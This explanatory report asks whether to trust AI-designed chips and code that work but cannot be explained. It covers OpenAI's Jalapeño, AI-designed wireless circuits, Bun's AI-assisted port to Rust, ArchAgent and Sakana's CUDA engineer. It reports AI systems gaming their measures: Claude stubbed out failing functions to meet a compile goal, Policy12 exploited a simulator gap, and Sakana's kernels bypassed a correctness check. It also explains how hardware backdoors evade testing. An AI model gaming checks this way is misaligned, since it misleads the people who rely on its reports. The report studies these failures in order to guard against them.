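# Trusting AI-designed chips and code that work but cannot be explained

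## What is being trusted when a design cannot be explained?

An unexplained design is a circuit or computer program that works although nobody can say why its parts are as they are. AI systems now write both, and some of their output is unexplained. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by engineers at Meta and academics at New York University and Stanford, reports that designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works.

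Suppose an AI system designs an inference chip, a processor that runs trained AI models but does not train them. The chip runs those models twice as fast as the best human design, and every test confirms both its speed and its answers. No engineer can explain why the circuit has the form it has. A company must decide whether to manufacture the chip, and its customers must decide whether to run their data through it.

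The decision to trust a chip design is hard to undo after manufacture because a fault in silicon can't be patched like one in software. *Week 13*, a post by Reddi and Tschand for a Harvard course, gives the example of Intel's Pentium processor, whose division circuit occasionally returned wrong results. The fault cost Intel $475 million in 1994.

### From specification to running chip

Chip design starts from a specification, the statement of what the design must do. For a multiplier, it might set the number formats, the rounding rule and the number of clock cycles an answer may take. Engineers can review a specification only by reading and debating it, since nothing exists yet to compare it with. Every later check relies on the specification, so all of them can miss a mistake in it.

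Designers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), the code that describes the digital circuit before software turns it into gates and a layout. Engineers check RTL mainly by simulation, feeding in inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Judging a design only by its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that a passing simulation shows how the design behaved in the runs that took place, but not how it would behave in any others. Even a simple processor has too many possible states to test them all. Reddi and Tschand estimate that one with 32 registers and a kilobyte of cache has about 2 to the power of 10,000. A machine that tested a billion states a second for the age of the universe would get through about 2 to the power of 88.

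The alternative is formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property for all inputs. Engineers mostly reserve it for small, critical blocks.

Synthesis software next converts the RTL into logic gates, and engineers run an equivalence check to formally verify that the gates give the same output as the RTL for every input. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires between them to produce the layout. Timing analysis calculates whether signals arrive within the clock period, design-rule checks test whether a factory can make the shapes, and another check compares the wiring in the layout with the intended circuit. Each of these checks gives a clear pass or fail, but a circuit that does the wrong thing can pass any of them.

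At tape-out, the finished design goes to the factory. When chips come back, engineers test them for manufacturing defects, which are faults in the copy rather than the design. They also run the chips in real systems to find design bugs that earlier checks missed, a stage that the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) calls post-silicon validation. Many design bugs are found only at this stage. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, respondents reported that only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. A vendor sponsored the survey and the respondents assessed their own projects, but the figure indicates that designs engineers could presumably explain were usually not right the first time either.

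The chip still needs kernels, small low-level programs that each carry out one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers check a kernel by timing it and by comparing its output with that of a slower reference version, allowing for small rounding differences. A bad kernel is far cheaper to replace than a bad chip, but an unexplained kernel raises the same questions.

### Unread, unexplained or inexplicable

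Engineers have long relied on output that nobody reads, such as the gates that synthesis software produces for a modern processor. Lee and colleagues describe how chip design software packages the expertise of specialists in synthesis, placement and manufacturing rules so that engineers who lack that expertise can use it.

Engineers can accept gates that nobody has read because a person wrote the RTL and can explain what each part is for, and the equivalence check shows that the gates match it. If an AI system also writes the RTL, engineers no longer have that explained original and can compare the design only against its specification. That may be enough for a multiplier, but the specification for a whole chip is rarely as complete.

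According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, the first AI design tools searched for better ways to place and route a circuit that engineers had defined, while for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip AI also helped optimise the arithmetic circuits. The start-up Architect Labs claims that its AI went further, generating and verifying the logic of its Redwood accelerator from a specification by two human architects. Redwood has so far run only on a reprogrammable chip, and nobody has manufactured it.

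"Nobody understands it" can mean different things. A design may simply be unread, because no one has spent the time or the vendor keeps it secret, and people could understand it given access and enough time. Or engineers may have read it and be able to trace every signal, but not yet see why the arrangement is a good one. In that case an explanation exists and research might find it, though no one can predict when. Or there may be no short explanation. An automated search can produce a circuit that is fast because of a great many small interactions, and the shortest full explanation of why it works could be about as long as the circuit itself.

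Philosophers have made related distinctions. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, trace opacity to missing technical knowledge, to deliberate concealment, and most fundamentally to a mismatch between human reasoning and mathematical optimisation. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if human nature prevents that person from ever knowing them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide this knowledge into two abilities, accessing every step and checking the steps in finite time.

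Their definition is about following a process, so a design can satisfy it and still be unexplained. An engineer who has traced every gate of a small adder may have no idea why it has that shape. It is also hard to tell an explanation that nobody has found from one that does not exist, because a failed search looks the same in both cases. When a vendor calls a design beyond human understanding, it has usually shown only that its own engineers stopped looking for an explanation.

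### Errors, gamed measurements and backdoors

An honest error is a mistake that nobody intended and no measurement rewarded. The Pentium fault was an honest error, caused by a flaw in a lookup table, and it appeared only for certain combinations of numbers. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, describes a similar error by an AI agent, which writes valid code that connects a clock signal to a reset pin.

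A gamed measurement is a good score obtained by exploiting the scoring method. Wang describes an agent that repairs its own test until the design passes. An optimiser could likewise appear to solve a timing problem by relaxing the clock requirement, or make a failing proof succeed by assuming an environment in which the failure cannot occur. Any search that rewards the score can produce such results without malice.

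A backdoor is a hidden function, put there on purpose, that acts only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, appears. A backdoor in a circuit is called a hardware Trojan. Backdoors can attack integrity (whether the outputs are right) or confidentiality (whether secrets stay inside), and one can fail while the other holds. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities, for example, were unintentional flaws rather than backdoors, but they let attackers extract secrets by measuring timing, even though the affected processors worked exactly as their designers intended.

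Passing tests is stronger evidence against honest errors than against gaming or backdoors. If an honest error shows up on a fraction p of inputs, then n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so a million clean tests are good evidence that the failure rate is under three in a million. For a chip that performs a billion operations a second, three in a million would still mean thousands of wrong answers every second. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the fault is unrelated to the tests. Gaming breaks this assumption because the design does well specifically on what is measured, and a backdoor breaks it because its author will pick a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain. In both cases, more tests of the same sort add very little evidence.

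Testing also loses value when the tests and the design share a source. Lee and colleagues see many cases in which AI has generated both, although the long-standing practice is to keep the two separate. Reddi and Tschand note that if both rest on the same misreading of the specification, the design passes verification even though it is wrong. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026), a study of AI-generated verification, warns that generated tests may run without problems and exercise much of the design, yet lack the input or the check that would expose a security violation.

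### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine it is often enough to know that a treatment works. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with him, summarise his case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows how. Choosing a less accurate system because people understand it therefore puts patients at risk, and London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Applied to chips, the argument is that refusing the faster design also has a downside, because the company then needs roughly twice as many chips for the same work.

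Two differences weaken the analogy with drugs. Nobody optimised aspirin to pass a clinical trial, whereas an AI system may have optimised its circuit against the same tests that buyers later rely on. Also, doctors cannot explain how lithium works because the science of the brain is incomplete, but engineers know how every kind of gate behaves, so they at least have a basis for explaining a circuit.

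Durán and Formanek offer a more general defence. They build on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, and a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher may believe the result of a simulation without following its steps, provided the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also want reasons for thinking the method reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

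- verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematical model and the results with the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results on which differently built models agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations but allow that their account can extend to other uses of computers. It gives mixed support for trusting an unexplained chip. Engineers can verify the design and compare its outputs with those of independently written versions. Established synthesis software has a track record from processing a great many designs, but a novel circuit has hardly any. Expert knowledge is weakened most because, as Lee and colleagues explain, reviewers normally trace a design's rationale and match it against structures they know, which they cannot do when an AI design follows no recognisable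 pattern. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source of support on its own, so on their view losing it need not rule out trust. They acknowledge that each method that certifies reliability must itself be reliable, and that they do not settle where this chain ends.

A high score alone is also not enough to justify trust under this theory. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network from 2016 that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. He denies that its output justified any belief about who was a criminal, because nothing in the study of crime supports inferring criminality from facial traits. That objection does not apply to a multiplier, since arithmetic settles whether its answer is right. But his point that a system may be reliable only locally does apply. IBM's Watson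 for Oncology had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

People who want an explanation point out that test results depend on the conditions tested. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in unexpected ways in real settings. A chip's tests cover the temperatures, workloads and number ranges that someone thought of. An adder might be fast because it omits a step that matters only for very large numbers. An engineer who knows this can predict where the adder will fail before anyone tests it there, while an engineer with only the test results knows just that it hasn't failed so far. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which concerns neural networks, compares predictions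 without explanations to the prophecies of an oracle.

An explanation also helps reviewers notice parts that serve no purpose. If they know what each block of a circuit should do, they can spot one that activates only on a particular 64-bit value the specification never mentions. In an unexplained design, no part has a known purpose, so that block looks like the rest. Ordinary tests will not reveal it either, because it doesn't change the outputs while dormant. A success rate is also a poor guide, because a leak of a customer's secrets would count as one failure among trillions of correct operations.

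A design that people can explain may still be flawed. Intel's engineers presumably understood how their division table was meant to work. Meltdown and Spectre exploited speculative execution, a technique that processor designers had adopted deliberately. If the AI system supplies the explanation, somebody has to check that too. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* calls explainability mandatory and proposes that agents supply a reasoning trace from each aim to each change in the circuit. But Hatherley and colleagues, though sympathetic to interpretable systems, warn that explanations extracted from a black box afterwards only approximate what it computes. A fluent explanation of a circuit may therefore be wrong about a critical block.

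An explanation adds more when tests can cover less of what a design does. A circuit without memory that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs. Engineers can test them all, and if all the products are right, they hardly need to know why the circuit has its shape to trust that it multiplies correctly. An inference chip has memory, an open-ended range of uses and data it must keep secret, so tests can cover only a very small sample of its behavior. The system that designed the chip may also have written the tests, and so helped choose that sample.

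## Which unexplained designs are already in use, and what was checked?

In the best-documented cases, the least understood designs are not the most widely used. The circuits that their designers admit they cannot explain are wireless components from university laboratories. Many people already run an AI-written program, but it is a close translation of code that humans understood. OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, falls between the two, and no customer depends on it yet.

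### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running large language models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed it, the chip company Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and the manufacturer Celestica contributed the boards and racks.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, during the chip's design, AI explored possible implementations, sped up verification and helped optimise the arithmetic circuits. After the chip was made, AI wrote kernels for it.

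*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI reduced the area of the SIMD units by 8% and of the matrix engine by 10%. SIMD units apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and the matrix engine multiplies the large grids of numbers that make up most of a language model's work. The report comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose analysts OpenAI invited into its laboratory. OpenAI also told them that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and used less power than the initial blocks. It did not give the manufacturing conditions, voltage or temperature for that comparison, all of which affect a circuit's speed and power.

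These savings are real but modest. If the two kinds of block filled half of the chip, cutting them by 8 to 10% would save 4 to 5% of its area. OpenAI attributes the chip's lead mainly to designing the processor, memory, network and software together around language models, so the chip's overall performance is weak evidence of how good the AI-optimised circuits are.

OpenAI says going from initial design to tape-out took nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they date to November 2025. The two figures start from different events, but they still don't quite agree, because the analysts also write that design work began in mid-2024. OpenAI credits the speed to its models, Broadcom's expertise and close work between its hardware and software teams, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

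OpenAI tested the Jalapeño chip on three models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems using Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. On GPT-OSS, it processed 85,448 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second for each kilowatt, against 44,960 for the GB200. OpenAI calculated these per-watt figures from each chip's published power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 for the GB200. Jalapeño's sustained draw in the tests stayed at or below 550 watts. It also completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast as the Nvidia systems.

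OpenAI supplied all of these numbers. The analysts watched runs of their own benchmark, InferenceX, in OpenAI's laboratory, but did not run the full suite themselves. They had seen no results from AgentX, their newer benchmark of long, multi-turn conversations, which they consider closer to real use. They regard Nvidia's newer Rubin chips as the fairer rival, although by their comparison Jalapeño also produced more output per megawatt than Rubin had in July.

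**Kernels.** OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three models running at high performance within two months, although none had been in the chip's original production plan. The AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. These parts were the attention blocks, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not apply to the full model. If the selected blocks took half the running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

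Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and a custom sanitizer, which reports faults such as access to the wrong memory as a program runs. The kernels are written in Gluon, OpenAI's own kernel language, which describes mathematically where each number is stored in the hardware. Some conversions between these arrangements can therefore be proved correct, but the proofs don't cover the rest of the kernel.

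The analysts also confirmed that all the models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as they do on Nvidia chips. This checks the whole chain, since a badly wrong circuit or kernel would probably spoil the answers, but it is only a coarse check on any one part.

OpenAI describes the Jalapeño chip as a "clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI". Engineers specify which data is local, when cores communicate and when they wait for each other. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, which would be hard to build if nobody understood the hardware.

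Shan and colleagues point out that some of the chip's behavior is less predictable. Each core can execute instructions out of order and has a cache, a small, fast memory that the hardware manages. To run at full speed, the core must fetch data before the program needs it, and it is harder to work out whether the data will arrive in time. They expect Codex to find the best timing for each kernel with little human help.

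The two descriptions can both be true, because one is mostly about what a program does and the other about how fast it runs. An engineer might read a Jalapeño kernel, confirm that it multiplies the right matrices in the right order, and still not know why its schedule is the fastest. Only the kernel's speed would be unexplained, and a user can measure that directly. It would be more worrying if the engineer didn't know whether its answers were correct.

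It is less clear how many of the Jalapeño kernels engineers have read. People took part in the early kernel work, but OpenAI later relied more on automation. When it began running the InferenceX tests, it had no kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek uses, and Codex wrote them without the kernel engineers intervening. An engineer may have reviewed them afterwards. OpenAI does not say in either of its two announcements that its engineers cannot understand the kernels or the arithmetic circuits, so Jalapeño is not a proven case of an inexplicable chip.

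In late August 2026, OpenAI had only engineering samples of its Jalapeño chip and was still qualifying it for production. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that it expects a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Jalapeño is further along than Redwood but has no service record yet.

All the published results come from the first version of the chip. A revised version was already in the factory, and the analysts expect it to do about 25% more work per watt. OpenAI will have to repeat its checks on whichever version it deploys. It plans to collect reliability data with its data-centre partners until January.

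OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, so no outside buyer will test the chip. Customers whose requests run on it will rely on OpenAI's own checks.

### Wireless circuits that their designers cannot explain

Researchers at Princeton University and IIT Madras departed much further from human design habits, though in a much smaller kind of circuit. They work on chips that send and receive very high-frequency radio signals. At these frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip matters as much as the transistors because it determines how signals travel, combine and reflect.

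An engineer normally starts from a familiar template, such as a spiral or a pair of coupled lines. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier Princeton paper, describes how the engineer then adjusts the template's dimensions, by trying a range of values or relying on experience, until it has the desired scattering parameters. Scattering parameters measure, at each frequency, how much of a signal entering at one connection is reflected and how much leaves at each of the others.

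In inverse design, the engineer specifies the desired response and an algorithm looks for a shape that produces it, which doesn't have to resemble any template. Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) reports that a team published its method in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024, and that its AI system creates both the metal structures and the circuits that go with them. The system takes minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*.

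The designs look random. Kaushik Sengupta, the lead author, told Live Science that "humans cannot really understand them", and Electronics Online quotes him adding that they can work better. Princeton University (2025) also reports that the group's AI-assisted designs often outperform traditional chips. Princeton is the designers' own institution, but the wireless community has given the work some of its main prizes, including the top award at a 2022 microwave symposium and a 2023 best-paper award from a leading circuits journal.

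A good result from a published design doesn't show how many other generated designs failed. That failure rate matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the method, but little to someone using one finished circuit, since they can measure that circuit.

A group at the University of Southern California (USC) has since produced circuits that are just as strange without any machine learning. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes the method, which Vinay Chenna developed with his supervisor Hossein Hashemi. It works as follows:

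1. The program divides the layout into a three-dimensional grid of tiny pixels, across as many as seven layers of metal. Each pixel either contains metal or doesn't.
2. It starts from a shape that an engineer would recognise, such as a spiral.
3. It flips a pixel at random and simulates the whole circuit.
4. If the simulated performance improves, it keeps the change. Otherwise it reverses it.
5. It repeats this thousands of times, considering only layouts that existing factories can make.

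Chenna estimates that a single component has 10³²⁴ possible layouts. About 1,076 pixels would be enough to give that many. He calculates that generating enough examples to train a neural network would take several decades, so he chose a guided random search.

The search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, so the final layout is the best one it found but may not be the best possible. It is also hard to explain how the layout works, because the program kept each piece of metal only for raising the score, and later changes may have altered what that piece does.

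Chenna accepts that he cannot at present explain why the geometries work. Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, says he cannot currently explain why they are better than his own.

Tower Semiconductor made these AI-designed chips using its standard processes, whereas many claims about AI-designed hardware have not been tested on manufactured chips. An early result was a power amplifier, which drives an antenna, for the frequencies that car radar uses. It reached over 30% power efficiency on a chip smaller than a grain of rice, and the paper describing it won a best-paper award at a 2025 conference. Two more papers followed at ISSCC 2026, the leading conference on chip design, one on a low-noise amplifier for receiving 5G signals and the other on filters for receivers. Each stage of the low-noise amplifier looks wrong by textbook standards, but together the stages outperform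 conventional designs.

Building and measuring the chip is an important check because the search relies on a simulator. After thousands of simulations, the search could settle on a shape that only appears to work because of an error in the simulator, and more simulation would repeat the error. If the fabricated chip's measured performance matches the simulation, the designers can largely rule out this problem for that chip.

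These circuits are also easier to test than a processor. A passive metal structure has no memory and responds to a signal in proportion to its strength, so measuring its scattering parameters across the relevant frequencies describes nearly everything it does at its connections. An amplifier needs more tests because its behaviour also changes with signal strength, temperature and the antenna attached to it, but an engineer can list those conditions and measure across them. Engineers can also use the equations of electromagnetism to predict and explain how any given shape will respond, but they do not know why this shape is a good choice among so many.

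The most extreme examples of unexplained hardware are a poor guide to unexplained inference chips, because tests can only sample those chips' behaviour. Both groups' designs are also still at the research stage. Princeton has gone on to lead a US effort to design better wireless chips, and Hashemi still describes faster products as a future prospect.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript software, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an AI model to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. He wanted to stop recurring crashes. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and Bun's code was using memory after releasing it or releasing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes.

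In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port took 11 days, with him as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which made the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so most of the account comes from an interested party.

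To port the code from Zig to Rust, Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and added a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files in parallel. For every change, two more copies saw only the new code and had instructions to find what was wrong with it.

One of those reviewers caught a fault in new code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library function to close a connection later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The review found real errors, but the writers and reviewers were the same model, so they could share misunderstandings.

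Claude also gamed a measurement in a small way. When Sumner set the goal of getting every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, then wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner noticed because he was reading the output, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The tests might have exposed the missing functions later, but the number of compiler errors, which was the measure at the time, would only have shown progress.

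Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run against the new version as easily as the old one. On one Linux system, it contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. Some tests looked for memory leaks, and others exhausted the machine's network connections or started about 10,000 processes. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and Sumner merged the port only once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

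The tests existed before the port, so they did not come from the same source as the new code. But they cover only situations Bun's developers thought of or had already seen go wrong.

**What the tests missed.** By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently:

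- A Zig check always ran the instruction inside it. The equivalent Rust check disappears from the version that users receive, and the instruction disappeared with it. Live updating of some web pages then failed for users while continuing to work in the developers' version.
- A temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that.
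- Certain text files with an odd number of bytes crashed the program. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
- One command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

None of these is mysterious. Once somebody noticed the symptom, an engineer could compare the Zig with the Rust and see the cause.

Other faults surfaced after the merge, but it is unclear how many the port caused. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an outside digest of changes to the code, lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week of the merge. Many of the 36 may have been in the Zig version, since a faithful translation carries old bugs across. Sumner gives one example of such a bug.

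The digest for 1 June, also from Changelog (2026), describes two more faults. Bun could crash when running several scripts at once, because it kept using text after releasing the memory that held it. It could also read past the end of a section of data and send the extra bytes over a network. The second fault could leak confidential data, and a test that checks only whether the expected data arrives could miss it. Changelog's *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), published four days later, lists more memory faults in several parts of the program.

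Rust was supposed to prevent many of these errors, but the compiler relaxes some of its guarantees in code that programmers mark as unsafe. In July, about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines were in unsafe blocks, often because Bun has to exchange data with libraries in other languages. The team has also started testing its parsers with automatically generated inputs, which had led to around 15 fixes after 100 billion runs. These inputs cover cases that no developer thought to include in the original test suite.

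Sumner argues that anyone who understands Bun's Zig code also understands the Rust translation. He read a lot of the Rust beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences, but one person could not have carefully read a change that added about a million lines in 11 days. Much of the Rust is therefore unread, but it can still be explained, because the reasons for its structure are the ones Bun's human developers had when they wrote the original.

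That may also limit how far the Bun example generalises. Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar migration needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite. A new AI-generated design would have no working original and, in most cases, no tests built up over years.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the port since 17 June 2026, before the port's official release. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a Bun version number that was not yet public in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

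The cloud company Prisma tested the new version on problems it had encountered with the old one. In one test, the old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096 repetitions. The new version also recovered its database connections after a pause that had reliably jammed the old one. These results are useful and come from outside Anthropic, but they concern faults Prisma already knew to look for.

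The official release, Bun 1.4, also passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, an older program whose behaviour Bun aims to reproduce. The Node.js developers wrote those tests for their own product, so the tests are less likely to reflect the Bun team's assumptions. Bun still fails some tests in the suite, and its developers acknowledge that it is not fully compatible with Node.js.

### The cases compared

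The table separates Jalapeño's circuits from its kernels, since they differ in both what engineers know and what OpenAI checked.

| Design | How far people understand it | Main checks | Who checked | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits | OpenAI describes the chip as clear to program, but has not said how far it can explain these circuits | Area, timing and power; performance of the whole chip | OpenAI; SemiAnalysis watched whole-chip runs | Not by late August 2026; first deployment planned by year-end |
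| Jalapeño's AI-written kernels | Engineers can in principle trace what they compute; the reason for their speed may be unexplained | Correctness checks, sanitizer, speed, GSM8K scores | OpenAI; SemiAnalysis confirmed the GSM8K scores | As above |
| Princeton and IIT Madras wireless circuits | The lead author says humans cannot really understand them | Performance against traditional designs | The designers | Research |
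| USC wireless circuits | The designers cannot explain them at present | Simulation after every change; performance of manufactured chips | The designers | Research |
| Bun in Rust | Close translation of code that people understand; one engineer read part of it | Over 60,000 existing tests, AI review, generated inputs, users' own tests | Sumner and his team; Prisma | Yes, since June 2026 |

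## How can a verified performance figure mislead?

Checks like those OpenAI ran on Jalapeño produce numbers from a simulator, a benchmark or a set of tests. An automated search tries thousands of designs and keeps those with the best numbers, including any that score well only because of a flaw in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of AI agents that optimise code, describes it as improving an easy-to-evaluate proxy for the real objective without improving the objective, and sometimes while harming it.

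### ArchAgent's disappearing writes

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs parts of processors. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, Google and Google DeepMind, had it design a cache replacement policy, which decides what data to discard when a processor's cache is full. Human designers have held competitions on this problem since 2010. The simplest common policy, least recently used (LRU), discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, the best human-designed policy when the project began, predicts when the program will next need each piece of data and discards the piece it expects to be needed last. Winning policies typically improve on earlier ones by only 1 to 3%.

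ArchAgent's language models write each new policy as code for ChampSim, a popular simulator that replays recordings of real programs and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The system feeds the scores back to the models, which build on the best policies so far.

In an early experiment, a design called Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3%, or by 4% when the processor also used prefetching (fetching data before the program requests it). Policy12 did this by bypassing the cache on some writes. On a real chip, those writes would go straight to main memory. The simulator, ChampSim, does not support that operation at the last level of cache, so the writes vanished. The cache kept useful data that they would have displaced, and the simulated memory had less work to do. A real processor that discarded writes this way would lose its users' data.

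ChampSim includes an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false, to catch bypassed writes. But the compiler drops the assertion when it optimises the simulator for speed, and the team needed the speed because a single simulation could take over 12 hours. No other check could have caught the problem, because ChampSim tracks where a program reads and writes but does not compute its results, so a lost write never led to a wrong answer.

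The false gain was also believable because, at 3 or 4%, it was only slightly larger than a typical competition win. ArchAgent's best legitimate policy for the same programs, Policy31, took 18 days to evolve. It beat Mockingjay by 0.7% without prefetching and 0.9% with it, so the gain from the loophole was more than four times the real improvement.

The prompt set a storage limit of 48 kilobytes and warned that breaking it would disqualify a policy, but the models occasionally did not follow their instructions, so people had to check the final candidates by hand. The team also switched on Policy31's four new mechanisms one at a time and found that two of them accounted for most of the gain. This takes a lot of work, but it gives engineers a reason besides the score to believe an improvement is real.

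Gupta and colleagues recommend simulators that are better verified or closer to the real hardware, such as ones that run the RTL. An RTL model carries the actual data, so if a write is lost, a program that depends on it will eventually crash or give a wrong result. RTL models run slowly in software, so the team suggests running them on reprogrammable chips.

The later *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to prefetchers and tightened the storage limit. Each design includes a function that reports the design's size, and the system rejects any design whose reported size exceeds the limit. The same models write both the design and the function, so they could undercount. The team used other language models to check that the function matched the design, and a person checked the final design.

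ArchAgent v2 also scored the final design on longer runs that included programs the search had never used. The design beat the winning human entry in a 2026 competition by 0.3% overall, but lost by about 1.5% on multi-core processors. Unseen programs are a good test of whether a design has been fitted too closely to the familiar ones, but a poor test of the simulator, because the evaluation still uses ChampSim and any flaw in it would affect the unseen programs too.

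Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) made larger changes with *CHIA*, a design framework from Berkeley. CHIA can keep the AI model and the verification tools in separate software containers, so that the model cannot alter its own tests. In one project, a model added new instructions to the RTL of an open-source processor. CHIA compared the processor with a trusted reference on random mixes of instructions, and the model received only the information it needed to fix failures. For two of the three sets of new instructions, the team then ran a full benchmark suite of more than 25 trillion instructions on reprogrammable chips.

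Separating the model from the tests would not have stopped Policy12, which relied on a gap in the simulator and did not alter the checking code. Running complete programs on the RTL probably would have stopped it, because a lost write has many chances to cause an error over 25 trillion instructions. Cui and colleagues assume the model may be wrong or unreliable but not malicious.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

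A year before ArchAgent, the Tokyo company Sakana AI had a similar problem with software. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. The system translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a CUDA kernel and then evolves faster versions.

Sakana reported a believable median speedup of 1.34 times across 250 tasks. It also reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, and released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

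Because the kernels were public, outsiders could run them, but they failed to reproduce the claimed speedups. Sakana's system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A reader using the name @main_horse helped to identify the problem, according to a company statement quoted in both Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) and *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the electronics site Hackster.

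A checker might run the reference version first and then release the memory that holds its answer. If the kernel being tested then allocates memory for its own output without clearing it, it may receive that same memory with the right answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing would then pass the check with an extremely fast time.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". He said preliminary results showed a real gain closer to 10 to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast, rather than up to 100 times.

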